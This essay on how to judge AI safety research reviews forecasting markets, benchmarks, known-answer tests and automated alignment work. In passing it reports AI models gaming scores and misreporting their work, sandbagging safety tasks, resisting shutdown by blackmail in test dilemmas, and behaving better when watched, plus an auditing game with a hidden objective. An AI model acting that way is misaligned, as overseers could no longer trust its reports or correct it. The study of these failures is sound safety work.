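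Later results have been a little weaker. In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of 0.43 between prices and outcomes, compared with 0.58 in the pooled data, and concluded that running a replication is much more informative than forecasting one. Some of the forecasting skill may not need a market. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* describes a project whose organisers set starting prices from each study's p-value, which measures how surprising its result would be if there were no real effect. The starting prices were right 76% of the time and the final prices 69%. That difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that trading helped.

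The largest test is SCORE, a programme that DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded from 2019. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that 865 researchers examined claims from 3,900 social science papers. They tried to replicate findings from 164 of the papers and succeeded for 49% of them. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports that 151 of 274 individual claims (55%) replicated.

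Two teams of human forecasters predicted whether 3,000 of the papers would replicate. One ran surveys and markets, and the other had people discuss each claim in groups before combining their estimates. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* scored both teams against 37 replications. Each had an AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.50 for guessing. The markets classified 73% of the replications correctly and the groups 68%. The Center for Open Science reports 78% and 76%, using whichever measure suited each method best.

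SCORE shows how much replication work the method can save, because 37 replications were enough to show that forecasts for 3,000 papers contained real information. But 37 outcomes are too few to show how much information the forecasts contained, since the AUC of 0.76 is consistent with a true value anywhere from roughly 0.6 to 0.9.

SCORE's automated systems failed to separate claims that replicated from claims that didn't (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026, *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*). Automated forecasts have improved since. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* covers a public competition that began in 2025. The competition used the Brier score, the average squared gap between a forecast and what happened, so lower is better and always answering 50% scores 0.25. None of the 10 teams beat 0.25 in the first round,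 and all 15 did in the second. Only 8 of 15 did in the third, which took its 41 claims from a different replication project, on health behaviour, even though the organisers counted each team's best model.

The organisers suspect the teams had got used to the earlier replication rates of 52% and 55%, but the rate in the third round was 46%. Forecasters who have learned to predict one kind of verdict may therefore do worse when the verdicts come from a new source. Automated markets can also include people. Chakravorti and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, found that mixed markets matched or beat purely artificial ones in all but a few cases.

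New results look harder to predict than replications. *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes* (Viganola, Buckles and colleagues, 2021) reports markets on 22 hypotheses that another DARPA programme was about to test, in which the 39 traders showed little skill. A trader betting on a replication already knows how large the original effect was and how strong the evidence for it looked, while a funder asking whether a proposed alignment method will work has no earlier result to start from.

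Replication is also a narrow verdict. It tests only part of a finding's soundness, and a finding that replicates may still be useless. Besides replication, SCORE tested whether the same analysis of the same data gave the same answer, and whether other reasonable analyses did. These measures were only weakly related to each other and to replication, so a forecast of one is a poor guide to the others.

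### What will the panel say?

Forecasters can also predict a verdict that is a judgment. In *Using prediction markets to forecast research evaluations*, Munafo, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015) invited chemists to bet on how 33 chemistry departments would score in the UK's 2014 research assessment. Sixteen took part, each with points worth £30.

The market's forecasts correlated at 0.71 with the departments' actual scores. The average of the traders' survey answers, collected before trading began, correlated at 0.80. The departments' scores in the previous assessment, six years earlier, correlated at 0.84, so looking up the old results would have worked at least as well as running the market. All three methods ranked the departments about equally well. The market was thin, with a median of four traders per department and no trades on two departments.

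Even a high correlation leaves room for errors that would matter to a university. The market forecast for Liverpool was 2.85, in the middle of the table, but the panel's grades gave it 3.50, the second-highest score. Munafo and colleagues suggest that forecasts could replace part, but not all, of a future assessment, with a random subset of departments fully assessed and forecasts used for the others. They expect universities to object to receiving money on the basis of a predicted score.

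Some of the forecasters' errors may have been faults in the verdict. Universities could choose which staff to submit, and departments that submitted a smaller share of their staff scored better than the survey had predicted. If those departments left out their weaker researchers, the survey may have been closer to the quality of the whole department than the official score was, even though the difference would still count as the forecasters' mistake.

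### What will one trusted person conclude?

A verdict can come from a single person whose judgment people trust. *Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* describes an experiment in which Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher known for checking the claims in books, picked ten claims from a history of the industrial revolution. Nineteen forecasters predicted how likely she would judge each claim to be true after about 45 minutes of research. She then investigated eight of the claims, chosen at random.

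The forecasters' average scored about as well as a 70% forecast of an event that then happens. Van Nostrand's own first estimates, which took three minutes each, scored about as badly as a 5% forecast of such an event. A second group, recruited from an online piecework site, also scored about that badly, though they had less time and didn't know whose opinion they were predicting.

This shows that interested outsiders can anticipate a careful researcher's conclusions, at least on eight claims from one book. But a forecast from the group cost an estimated 20% more than asking Van Nostrand directly. Most of the improvement came from the first two predictions on each claim, so a much smaller group might have been worth the cost. Van Nostrand also saw the forecasters' evidence, with their opinions removed, before reaching her conclusions, so the forecasters may have influenced the verdict they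 were trying to predict.

Forecasting a researcher's verdicts could also work in AI safety if someone with excellent judgment had time to assess only a tenth of the proposals a funder receives. But the forecasts would reproduce that person's blind spots too. In the experiment, the estimate of how much the forecasters had added depended on taking Van Nostrand's conclusions as the truth.

### What will LessWrong vote for?

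Forecasts of a later verdict already exist in AI safety on a small scale. When a LessWrong post reaches 100 points from readers' votes, a program opens a market on Manifold, where people bet play money on whether the post will finish in the top 50 of LessWrong's annual review, held a year or more later. Every market starts at 14%. *The LessWrong team was selling dollars for 86 cents* explains that 364 posts from 2024 reached 100 points, so 14% is the share that will make the top 50.

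Nobody appears to have published an overall accuracy score for these markets, and many had no traders. The market for an announcement of the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's death started at the same 14% as the others, although few voters would choose it as one of the year's best posts. Manifold's *Will "Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024" make the top fifty* stood at 24% after one person had staked about ten units of play money, so the price reflected only that person's opinion.

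More traders would make the prices better predictions of the vote. *Voting results for the 2024 Review* reports that 363 people voted on 2024 posts, of whom 135 cast at least six votes. The markets reward being "in tune with the vibe of LessWrong", which one keen trader called useful and gave as a reason for betting.

### Will the field go the same way?

Some recent benchmarks for AI models use a field's later publications as the verdict. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six language models the literature on four areas of AI research up to the end of 2025 and had them write more than 90,000 research proposals. It then compared the proposals with papers published in the same areas between January and August 2026.

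Zhong and colleagues measured how much earlier work the AI proposals and human papers cited in common. They also broke each proposal and paper down into its type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan, and counted how many of the human papers' features appeared in at least one similar proposal. Human papers overlap only modestly with each other, so they used that overlap as the human level. The AI proposals reached about 26% of that level on citations and 18% on ideas. The proposals matched researchers' problems and motivations much more often than their approaches and plans.

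*Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) sets models a similar task across 52 topics. Such benchmarks are easy to score without a panel, but they measure how well a model predicts what a field will do, not whether the field should do it. In 1865, a proposal to count the offspring of pea plants, as Mendel did, would have matched almost nothing that biologists published over the next decade. If most AI researchers spend a year on work that speeds up the development of dangerous systems, a model that proposes the same work gets a high score. The scores will also become harder to interpret as researchers take more of their ideas from AI, since their papers will then resemble AI proposals for that reason alone.

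Zhong and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They asked experts to rate proposals and papers without telling them which were which, and the proposals that matched no human paper received the lowest ratings. The experts therefore judged the unmatched proposals to be mostly weak ideas rather than neglected opportunities. This is reasonable evidence about the average proposal, but weaker evidence about the rare one whose value a whole field has missed, because experts in that field may miss it too.

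Oddly, in the area of machine learning systems, Llama 4 Scout, an open model from April 2025, matched 5.95% of the human ideas, while a Google model released in July 2026 matched 2.32% under the same set-up. This is probably because the score depends partly on something other than taste, such as how varied or vague a model's proposals are, though the older model may have better taste.

### From the verdict to true value

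In every one of these cases, the forecasts can be good predictions of the verdict and still tell us little about true value. Suppose that forecasts correlate at 0.8 with a panel's verdict, as the chemists' survey did, and that the verdict correlates at 0.5 with true value. The second figure is a guess, since nobody can measure it. The correlation between the forecasts and true value then has to lie within

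0.8 × 0.5 ± √((1 − 0.8²) × (1 − 0.5²)) = 0.40 ± 0.52

or anywhere from −0.12 to 0.92. It is 0.40 if the forecasts carry no information about value beyond what is in the verdict.

The top of the range would require forecasters who mostly predict the paper's real value rather than the panel's quirks. Forecasters near the bottom have learned only the quirks. Forecasters who knew nothing about value, but could predict every other influence on the panel, would correlate with its verdict at 0.87. That is a higher correlation than in the example, but their forecasts would be useless for choosing research.

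| Forecasts with verdict | Verdict with value | Lowest possible | With no extra information | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.50 | −0.12 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.56 | 0.99 |

Perfect forecasts of this panel's verdict would correlate with value at 0.50, only slightly better than the 0.40 from good forecasts. Improving the panel until its verdict correlated with value at 0.7 would raise the forecasts' correlation with value more, even with the same forecasters.

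As with reciprocal scoring, a forecaster who knows more than the panel has no reason to reveal what she knows, because she earns most by predicting the panel's grade.

### When forecasts decide what gets funded

A forecast becomes harder to score once somebody acts on it. If a funder supports only the proposals with the best forecasts, nobody finds out how the others would have turned out, and forecasters have little reason to think about proposals that are unlikely to be chosen.

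Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) tried a solution in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*. In their market, 162 social scientists bet on whether 41 online experiments would replicate, knowing that the prices would decide which ones were repeated. The researchers repeated the 12 with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest and 2 of the remaining 17 at random. Each of those 17 had a 12% chance of being picked, so the researchers multiplied the payment for a correct bet on them by 8.5 to compensate. Of the top 12 experiments, 83% replicated, compared with 33% of the bottom 12, although chance can strongly affect results in groups this small.

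A funder who copied this would have to give some grants at random, including a few to proposals that forecasters thought poor. That is a real drawback, but random selection also means that the funding decision reveals nothing about a project's quality. When a funder chooses deliberately, a forecast of how well a project will do *if funded* partly reflects the chance that the funder saw something the forecasters didn't.

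Money also gives people a reason to manipulate the forecasts. With £30, a chemist could easily move the price in a market with four traders, and if research funding followed the price, the department could gain far more than the chemist lost. In a busy market, other traders could profit by correcting the price, but only if they knew the subject well and had money to bet. Public attention can distort prices even when nobody intends it. *Mantic Monday 8/28/23* (2023) argues that bets on a supposed room-temperature superconductor followed media excitement, while the best-informed physicists were sceptical all along. The implied probability rose to between 40% and 50% before falling to between 5% and 10%.

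The panel's verdict also needs to be protected from the forecasts. If panel members can see the forecasts, their judgments may drift towards them, which would make the forecasts look more accurate than they were. A high forecast could also bring a paper readers and grants, and so improve the record that the panel later examines.

### Waiting for the verdict

Long delays make all of this harder. A contract that pays 100 points in ten years is worth about 61 today to somebody who could earn 5% a year elsewhere, so its price would not rise much above 61 even if everyone were certain it would pay. Organisers can fix this by paying interest on the stakes or by using surveys with prizes, but feedback would still be slow. A forecaster who makes her first predictions in 2026 would not learn how accurate they were until 2036, and the field would have changed by then.

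One could break the wait for the panel's verdict into stages. Forecasters in 2026 would predict what a new group will forecast in 2028, and so on until the panel meets, so each group would get its score within two years. But if the panel never meets, forecasts are scored only against other forecasts. The method then has the same weakness as reciprocal scoring, in which two groups can agree without either being right.

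Using AI forecasters can avoid part of the delay. If a model's training data ends in early 2025, an organiser can ask it about events from later that year and score its answers immediately. *Proof of Time* does this by giving models only evidence from before a cutoff date and checking their judgments against a later snapshot. Human forecasters can't be tested this way because they can't set aside what they have learned since the cutoff.

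AI models have also become very good at forecasting in general. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) shows that the best AI systems now roughly match professional forecasters on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. In late 2024 the professionals still led the best system by 8.9 points on the site's head-to-head score, according to *Metaculus Q4 AI Benchmarking bots are closing the gap*, although that lead could have been due to chance. The replication competition suggests that forecasting whether a paper will impress a panel may be harder than forecasting the news. Even so, a funder can now get a competent forecast for every paper in the field at little cost, but it lacks an outcome worth predicting.

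### Forecasting concrete consequences

Forecasters could predict events that bear on risk, rather than predicting a panel's opinion. For a paper on detecting deception in AI models, they might estimate the chance that its main result will hold on the next generation of models, and the chance that a major developer will use the method within two years. Both questions would usually be settled sooner than a ten-year review. Whether the result holds also depends very little on anyone's taste. Christiano made a prediction of this type when he expected debate to work on fairly small models. It turned out to be wrong, and that was the clearest lesson of the RLHF dispute.

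Whether developers adopt a safety method is a weaker test of its value. Companies widely adopted RLHF, and people still disagree about whether it reduced risk. A developer may use a method because it makes a product more pleasant, or may use it without telling anybody, in which case a forecast about adoption can't be resolved fairly. Even a correct forecast doesn't show whether the developer would otherwise have adopted something just as good.

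Such forecasts can still narrow down a disagreement. Suppose one paper's result has a 60% chance of holding up, and developers have a 30% chance of using the method if it does, so the chance of both is 18%. For a second paper, the chance of both is 5%. If the two methods would reduce risk equally once in use, the first paper's expected benefit is 3.6 times as large. Anyone who prefers the second paper on these forecasts has to believe that its method, once in use, would reduce risk more than 3.6 times as much as the first. No event will show whether that belief is correct, but the funder at least knows that the choice depends on it.

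Collecting these forecasts takes little effort. In *Forecasting the Results of Experiments*, DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt (2020) asked 106 people to predict the results of three ongoing field experiments in development economics, and judged that 15 to 30 forecasters would be enough for a precise average. A precise average may still be wrong, because forecasts can shift with the response format. Among people who answered with a slider, those given twice the range predicted effects averaging 0.21 standard deviations, compared with 0.12 for the others. Organisers who want to compare papers should therefore use the same format for each, and they should collect the forecasts before the results exist, so that nobody can claim to have known them all along.

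## Which parts of AI safety research have answers that can be checked?

We can test whether a method for detecting deception still works on the next generation of models, but we can't yet test how much it would reduce the risk from a system far more capable than any that exists. If a judge does well on the questions we can test, we might have some reason to trust her on the others.

In the 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts alignment research by how people can evaluate it. He hopes AI systems will do much of this research, which would help only if somebody could tell whether their work was good.

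Carlsmith separates judging an output from judging the process that produced it. A physicist could check the accuracy of a string theory textbook by working through its equations. Someone who can't follow the equations could ask who wrote it and how reliable the author's other work has been. Most real evaluation mixes the two, and the process matters more as the output gets harder to judge. Reviewers who are impressed by a famous laboratory are judging the process badly, because a researcher's record on problems with known answers is much better evidence. We also tend to have good evidence that a human colleague is trying to do good work and not just to look as if she is. Carlsmith points out that such evidence may be harder to get for an AI system.

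He then divides research into three broad kinds:

| Kind of research | How people find out whether it is good | Examples from AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a numerical score | They run the method and read off the score | Making a model cheat or flatter users less often |
| Ordinary science | They run experiments, interpret them, and test what the interpretation predicts | Working out what happens inside a model |
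| Conceptual research | They think and argue about it | Descriptions of how AI could go wrong, overall strategies |

Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly strong record of judging ordinary science, partly because they can use experiments to correct their mistakes and mathematicians can usually agree on whether a proof is right. He thinks people's record on conceptual research is weak, since disagreements in philosophy, futurism and politics are hard to resolve.

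Some conceptual research becomes testable later. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues could only argue about whether a model might pursue its own objective while appearing to follow its makers', but researchers can now run experiments on that question. A single paper can also make claims that differ in how easily they can be checked. It was easy to check Christiano and colleagues' 2017 claim that agents could learn Atari games from human preferences, but much harder to check the hope that the technique would lead to better ways of overseeing far more capable AI.

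### Ten failures with a score

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents tasks with numerical scores. The tasks covered ten ways in which models misbehave, including deception, flattering users, leaking private information and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for a training method that would fix it in a small open model. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and received a score, then tried again, for up to 48 hours.

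Each failure had three to five benchmarks (standard tests). A method's score on each benchmark was the share it closed of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores, which is zero if any score is zero. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would have an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of 0.

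For comparison, 28 human researchers proposed 30 methods for seven of the ten failures. They averaged 2.5 years in AI safety, had each written a paper on at least one of the failures, and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Anthropic's own summary, *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and the humans 20%.

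The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans had one attempt and no feedback, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. The highest of many noisy scores is too high on average. If all 150 methods were equally good and the error in each score had a standard deviation of 3 points, the top score would be about 8 points too high on average.

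The more important results are on tests the agents had not been trying to pass. On a benchmark the agents never saw, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. The chosen methods also did better in almost all conditions under Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour in another. They still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. When agents had only one benchmark to improve, the gains did not carry over to other tests.

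This is good evidence that the methods changed how these models behave, and did not just teach them to pass particular tests. But the tests were not fully independent of each other. The held-out benchmark for power seeking was a set of unseen games from the same collection of text adventures the agents had worked on. Claude Sonnet 4.6 both conducted and judged the audits, so they could have missed problems that it and the agents, which ran on another Claude model, both tend to overlook.

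The fixes also made the models worse at following precise instructions. An earlier version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, shows drops in all ten cases, of 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly reduced a model's general abilities, but their check missed these drops because it could reliably detect only losses of more than about 11 to 13 points.

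In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. The trained model scored 65% on Petri's audits, close to the 72% scored by the version Anthropic released. This experiment more closely resembles the problem of aligning future systems, but the agent was trying to improve the model's audit score, so the audits were no longer an independent check.

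In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report a similar success on another scored task, in which agents had to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The agents also outperformed human researchers.

These results show that AI agents can find fixes for known failures that have good tests, but there are no benchmarks for failures nobody has noticed. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the fixes would survive extensive further training on other tasks. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) proposes more research tasks with scores but accepts that people still have to decide which scores are worth raising. Some questions are also hard to turn into a score, according to the post, for example whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models. That question matters most for the true value of the ten fixes.

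### Measured results as the answer key

*TASTE* used the preferences of confident researchers as its answer key. If labels like these were right 80% of the time, a judge who was always right would score 80%, while one who agreed with the researchers every time, mistakes included, would score 100%. Such a test can't show that a model has better judgment than the people who supplied the answers. Zhong and colleagues accept a similar limit for their own benchmark, where a low match with later papers does not by itself imply low quality.

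Biologists have already run into this limit. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) summarises a talk by Samira Nedungadi of SecureBio, who said that the latest models match or beat human experts on many biology benchmarks. The benchmark answers record expert consensus, which models now predict better than any individual expert. Her group therefore asks models to predict the results of unpublished experiments.

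In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) used measured results to judge a different skill, choosing experiments. They set eight AI development problems, each with a numerical score. A human or an AI model decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. A separate AI agent wrote the code to minimize the effect of programming skill. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing time on a single chip.

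They measured skill by the computing time needed to reach a given score. If an expert needs 40 hours and a model needs 20, the model has a multiplier of 2. At least two human experts attempted each problem, 24 in all, and the best expert attempt on each problem served as the baseline. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by the model cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

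The model could beat the experts whether or not they liked its experiments. The interval is wide because there were only eight problems and results varied greatly between them. Opus 5.5 refused to attempt one problem, but excluding that problem for everyone barely changed its multiplier.

The tasks in *TASTE* and *TasteVal* also differ, so the answer keys alone may not explain why models do badly on the first and well on the second. The *TASTE* researchers compared short proposals for safety research that nobody had carried out. In *TasteVal*, somebody else had already chosen the problem, and each experiment gave quick feedback on what to try next. Jaffe and Sherburn say that they did not measure the ability to pick problems worth solving, which is a large part of what a funder wants to know.

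Most of the topics Jaffe and Sherburn list are also part of ordinary AI development, such as preparing training data, though one is making models resist adversarial prompts. A researcher with a high multiplier could use that skill to make AI safer or to build more powerful AI sooner. Jaffe and Sherburn use their results in forecasts of when superhuman AI will arrive. *TasteVal* therefore provides known answers for testing one research skill, but it doesn't measure whether the research is good for the world.

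### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that people spoil a measure by making it a target. Traag warns of one example, funding allocated by citations. Someone who wants a higher score can improve what it is supposed to measure or change something else that affects the score, and will probably do whichever is easier.

At the Seoul workshop, Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT described asking a coding agent to improve the prompt for a toy planning problem. The agent wrote the answer into the prompt. The planner then got a perfect score, although it had become no better at planning.

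Luck can have the same effect. Chen and colleagues caught their agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those cases, an agent had resubmitted the same method to try to get a better score by chance.

A score can also mislead when nobody cheats. In fictional dilemmas, some earlier Claude models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to fix this by training models on examples of an AI system behaving well in very similar dilemmas. Examples that only showed good behaviour reduced misconduct on the test from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the AI system also explained its values reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of these reduced it to about 1%.

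But training on these dilemmas did not reduce misconduct in separate audits, which covered a wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues then trained a model to give thoughtful advice to users facing their own ethical dilemmas. That model matched the best result on the original test with about one twenty-eighth as much training data, and it also did better in the audits.

Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas similar to those in the original test, where the model then almost never resorted to blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues found that it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Anyone who looked only at the original test would have thought the two approaches worked equally well. Training on similar dilemmas may even have been harmful, because it made the test less able to detect the remaining problem.

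The audits are measures too, and they would lose their value in the same way if developers trained models to pass them. They are informative for now because they differ from the training examples. Researchers who report improved safety scores should therefore state which tests they used while developing the method and which they held back.

### Safety scores that rise on their own

A safety score can also rise because models are becoming more capable in general. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined how often this happens. For each of 26 chat models, it combined results on ordinary benchmarks, such as mathematics and general knowledge, into one capability score. It then checked whether the more capable models also ranked higher on safety benchmarks.

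| Safety benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike | 0.33 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text adventures | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |

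Capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, so the first three benchmarks in the table look much like tests of capability. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting a gain in capability as progress in safety. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, the three benchmarks lack discriminant validity, because they don't separate safety from capability.

If a benchmark score goes up whenever a company builds a larger model, it would probably have gone up without any safety research, so the researchers should get little credit for the rise. The property it measures can still be important, since a model that believes fewer falsehoods may well be safer. As Ren and colleagues recognise, a low correlation with general capabilities doesn't make a benchmark good. A benchmark that gave out random numbers would have a correlation of about zero.

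*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 56 benchmarks and tested whether those with the same label ranked models in the same order. Capability benchmarks generally did. For safety benchmarks labelled as measuring refusal, bias or the detection of unsafe content, the correlations within each label were often close to zero or negative. An improvement on one bias benchmark is therefore weak evidence of improvement on another. The benchmarks may still be well designed, because "bias" may cover several properties that don't go together.

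Many benchmarks also don't reflect how people use AI. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that 68% of the safety benchmarks it reviewed test a single exchange with a model, although models now often work for hours as agents. Poor statistics are common in AI benchmarks generally. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes a review of 445 benchmark papers, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

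*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) points out that a benchmark can be valid for one use and not for another. In an example from Ren and colleagues, comparing different models by their Brier scores mostly shows which model is more accurate, but the same score can help compare ways of making one model's confidence more realistic. Similarly, a safety benchmark that is no good for ranking companies may still show whether a change to one model helped.

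### Planted errors and planted flaws

A known-answer test gives judges items whose answers the organiser already knows. An organiser can plant errors in papers and see which reviewers find them, or train a model to have a hidden flaw and see who discovers it. The answers don't depend on the judges' opinions or on citation counts. Such tests therefore provide something like a fixed point for checking measures of research quality, at least for soundness, as the melting point of ice does for thermometers.

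Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) sent reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal, papers in which they had planted nine major errors. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine (about 29%) in the first paper, and training them made little difference. If three reviewers with this success rate missed errors independently, they would find about 64% between them, but fewer if they tended to miss the same ones.

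The test should also include sound papers, because a reviewer who flags every paper would find every planted error. Suppose a reviewer flags 8 of 10 flawed papers and 2 of 10 sound ones. In a field where only 10% of papers have such a flaw, she would flag 8 flawed papers and 18 sound ones out of every 100, so fewer than a third of her flags would be correct.

Researchers call the version with models an auditing game. In 2025 Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in the programs that scored its answers. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. Three teams found it, but the fourth, which could converse with the model but had no access to its internals or training data, did not.

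The study involved only one model and four teams, so it is weak evidence of how often audits succeed. But it shows how a known answer can make part of safety research checkable. If a new interpretability tool helps teams find planted flaws they would otherwise miss, that is evidence the tool works, and it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the tool.

People can only plant errors they have thought of, though, and a reviewer who is good at spotting a badly randomised trial may be bad at noticing that a whole field relies on a false assumption. The same method can't test how well reviewers judge importance, because the organiser would have to know which of two sound papers will reduce risk more.

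Another problem with known-answer tests of AI judges is that a judge may recognise the planted items, in which case its score may not show how it behaves on the rest. Lu Wang of the University of Michigan told the Seoul workshop that models complied with developers' instructions more often when they believed somebody was watching, and that the gap grew as the stated chance of being watched rose.

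### Can we trust good judges on the rest?

Known-answer tests would be far more useful if success on them told us whom to believe about everything else. The argument for this has three steps:

1. A judge is usually right about the items we can check.
2. She is about as good at judging the items we can't check.
3. We can therefore trust her on those items too.

The second step is to generalize from the checkable items to the rest. This would be safe if the checkable items were a random sample, as in the forecasting scheme where a panel grades 20 papers out of 200. But whether we can check a claim depends on what it is about. Checkable claims tend to concern systems that already exist and effects that appear quickly, and both may make them easier to judge.

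Suppose a judge assesses 100 claims. We can check 40 of them, and she is right about 36 of those. If she is equally good at the rest, she is right about 90% of all the claims. Without that assumption, she could be right about anywhere from none to all of the other 60, so her overall accuracy could be anywhere from 36% to 96%.

A funder may need only the weaker premise that the better of two judges on checkable items is also the better judge of the rest. *TasteVal* provides some support for this. Jaffe and Sherburn repeated four of their tasks without telling the models how they would score the results. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and Claude Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. The original figures would have overstated how well the models do without a clear score by a factor of about two, but Opus 5.0 still did much better than Opus 4.5. With only four tasks, neither fall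 was statistically significant.

Chen and colleagues' results and the advice experiment by Kutasov and colleagues also show that an improvement in one situation can carry over to quite different ones. But these findings are about how models behave after training, and a person's judgment of research may not transfer the same way. No published study appears to have directly tested this transfer in people who judge safety research.

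Some evidence also counts against the bridge. Training on dilemmas that resembled the test did not help in the audits, and safety benchmarks with the same label often give conflicting results. In the competition to predict replications, fewer teams beat a constant forecast of 50% when the claims came from a new source. Jaffe and Sherburn noticed that the strongest human experts measured how much results varied between identical runs and ignored any improvement smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. Not repeating experiments may do little harm when a reliable score soon exposes mistakes, but much more when there is no score.

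The history of physics shows that human judges can share a mistake. Many nineteenth-century physicists, including William Thomson, whose work put temperature on a firm theoretical footing, believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether. They were right about many things they could check, but their mistake about the aether persisted until physicists had better experiments and, in 1905, a better theory.

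In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry about tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgment is systematically wrong. One such task is deciding what experiments on today's models imply about a much more capable one. They use physicists' belief in the aether as an example of how unreliable scientists' judgment can be before experiments correct it.

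They expect AI systems to make this problem worse, even if none tries to sabotage the research. Training an AI system to produce work that people approve of removes the mistakes people notice and leaves the ones they miss. Existing models also appear to behave worse on harder tasks. When the coding task was impossible, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished 29% of the time. A good record on possible tasks would not have revealed this. frmsaul adds that OpenAI caught GPT-6 Astra deliberately underperforming on safety research tasks, so even the weaker premise about ranking may fail for AI judges.

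Bowkis and colleagues also warn that a conclusion can be badly wrong even when every paper behind it is sound. For example, ten papers might each double the odds that a new model is safe. If we start from even odds and treat the papers as independent, the chance that the model is unsafe falls to about 0.1%. If all ten depend on the same untested assumption and together provide no more evidence than one, the chance is 33%. We could not learn which figure is closer to the truth by checking each paper's results.

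Carlsmith is more optimistic. He agrees conceptual research is hard to evaluate, but thinks AI systems could first do much of the research that experiments can check. Some of that work would test ways to help people judge harder questions. He also expects commercial pressure to help, because companies need to evaluate AI work in many other fields.

The two sides disagree mainly about whether there will be time to correct mistakes. In most sciences, a mistaken judgment leads to a failed experiment, and researchers try again. Bowkis and colleagues fear that a mistaken judgment about alignment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone notices the error.

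Bowkis and colleagues suggest some tests that would come closer to the hard cases, but report no results from them. Non-experts could judge questions that they find difficult but experts can answer. AI systems could work on research projects that people finished after the systems' training data ended, so that the results exist but the systems haven't seen them. One team could hide errors in a large collection of papers, and another could try to find them.

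A judge who did well on such tests would deserve more trust than one who had only reviewed papers with planted errors, but somebody can already answer every question in them. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, Charlie Griffin of the UK AI Security Institute asks how much research that looks good on measurable goals advances the goals we can't measure. The only direct test of work on aligning a superintelligence might be to build one, which would not be safe.
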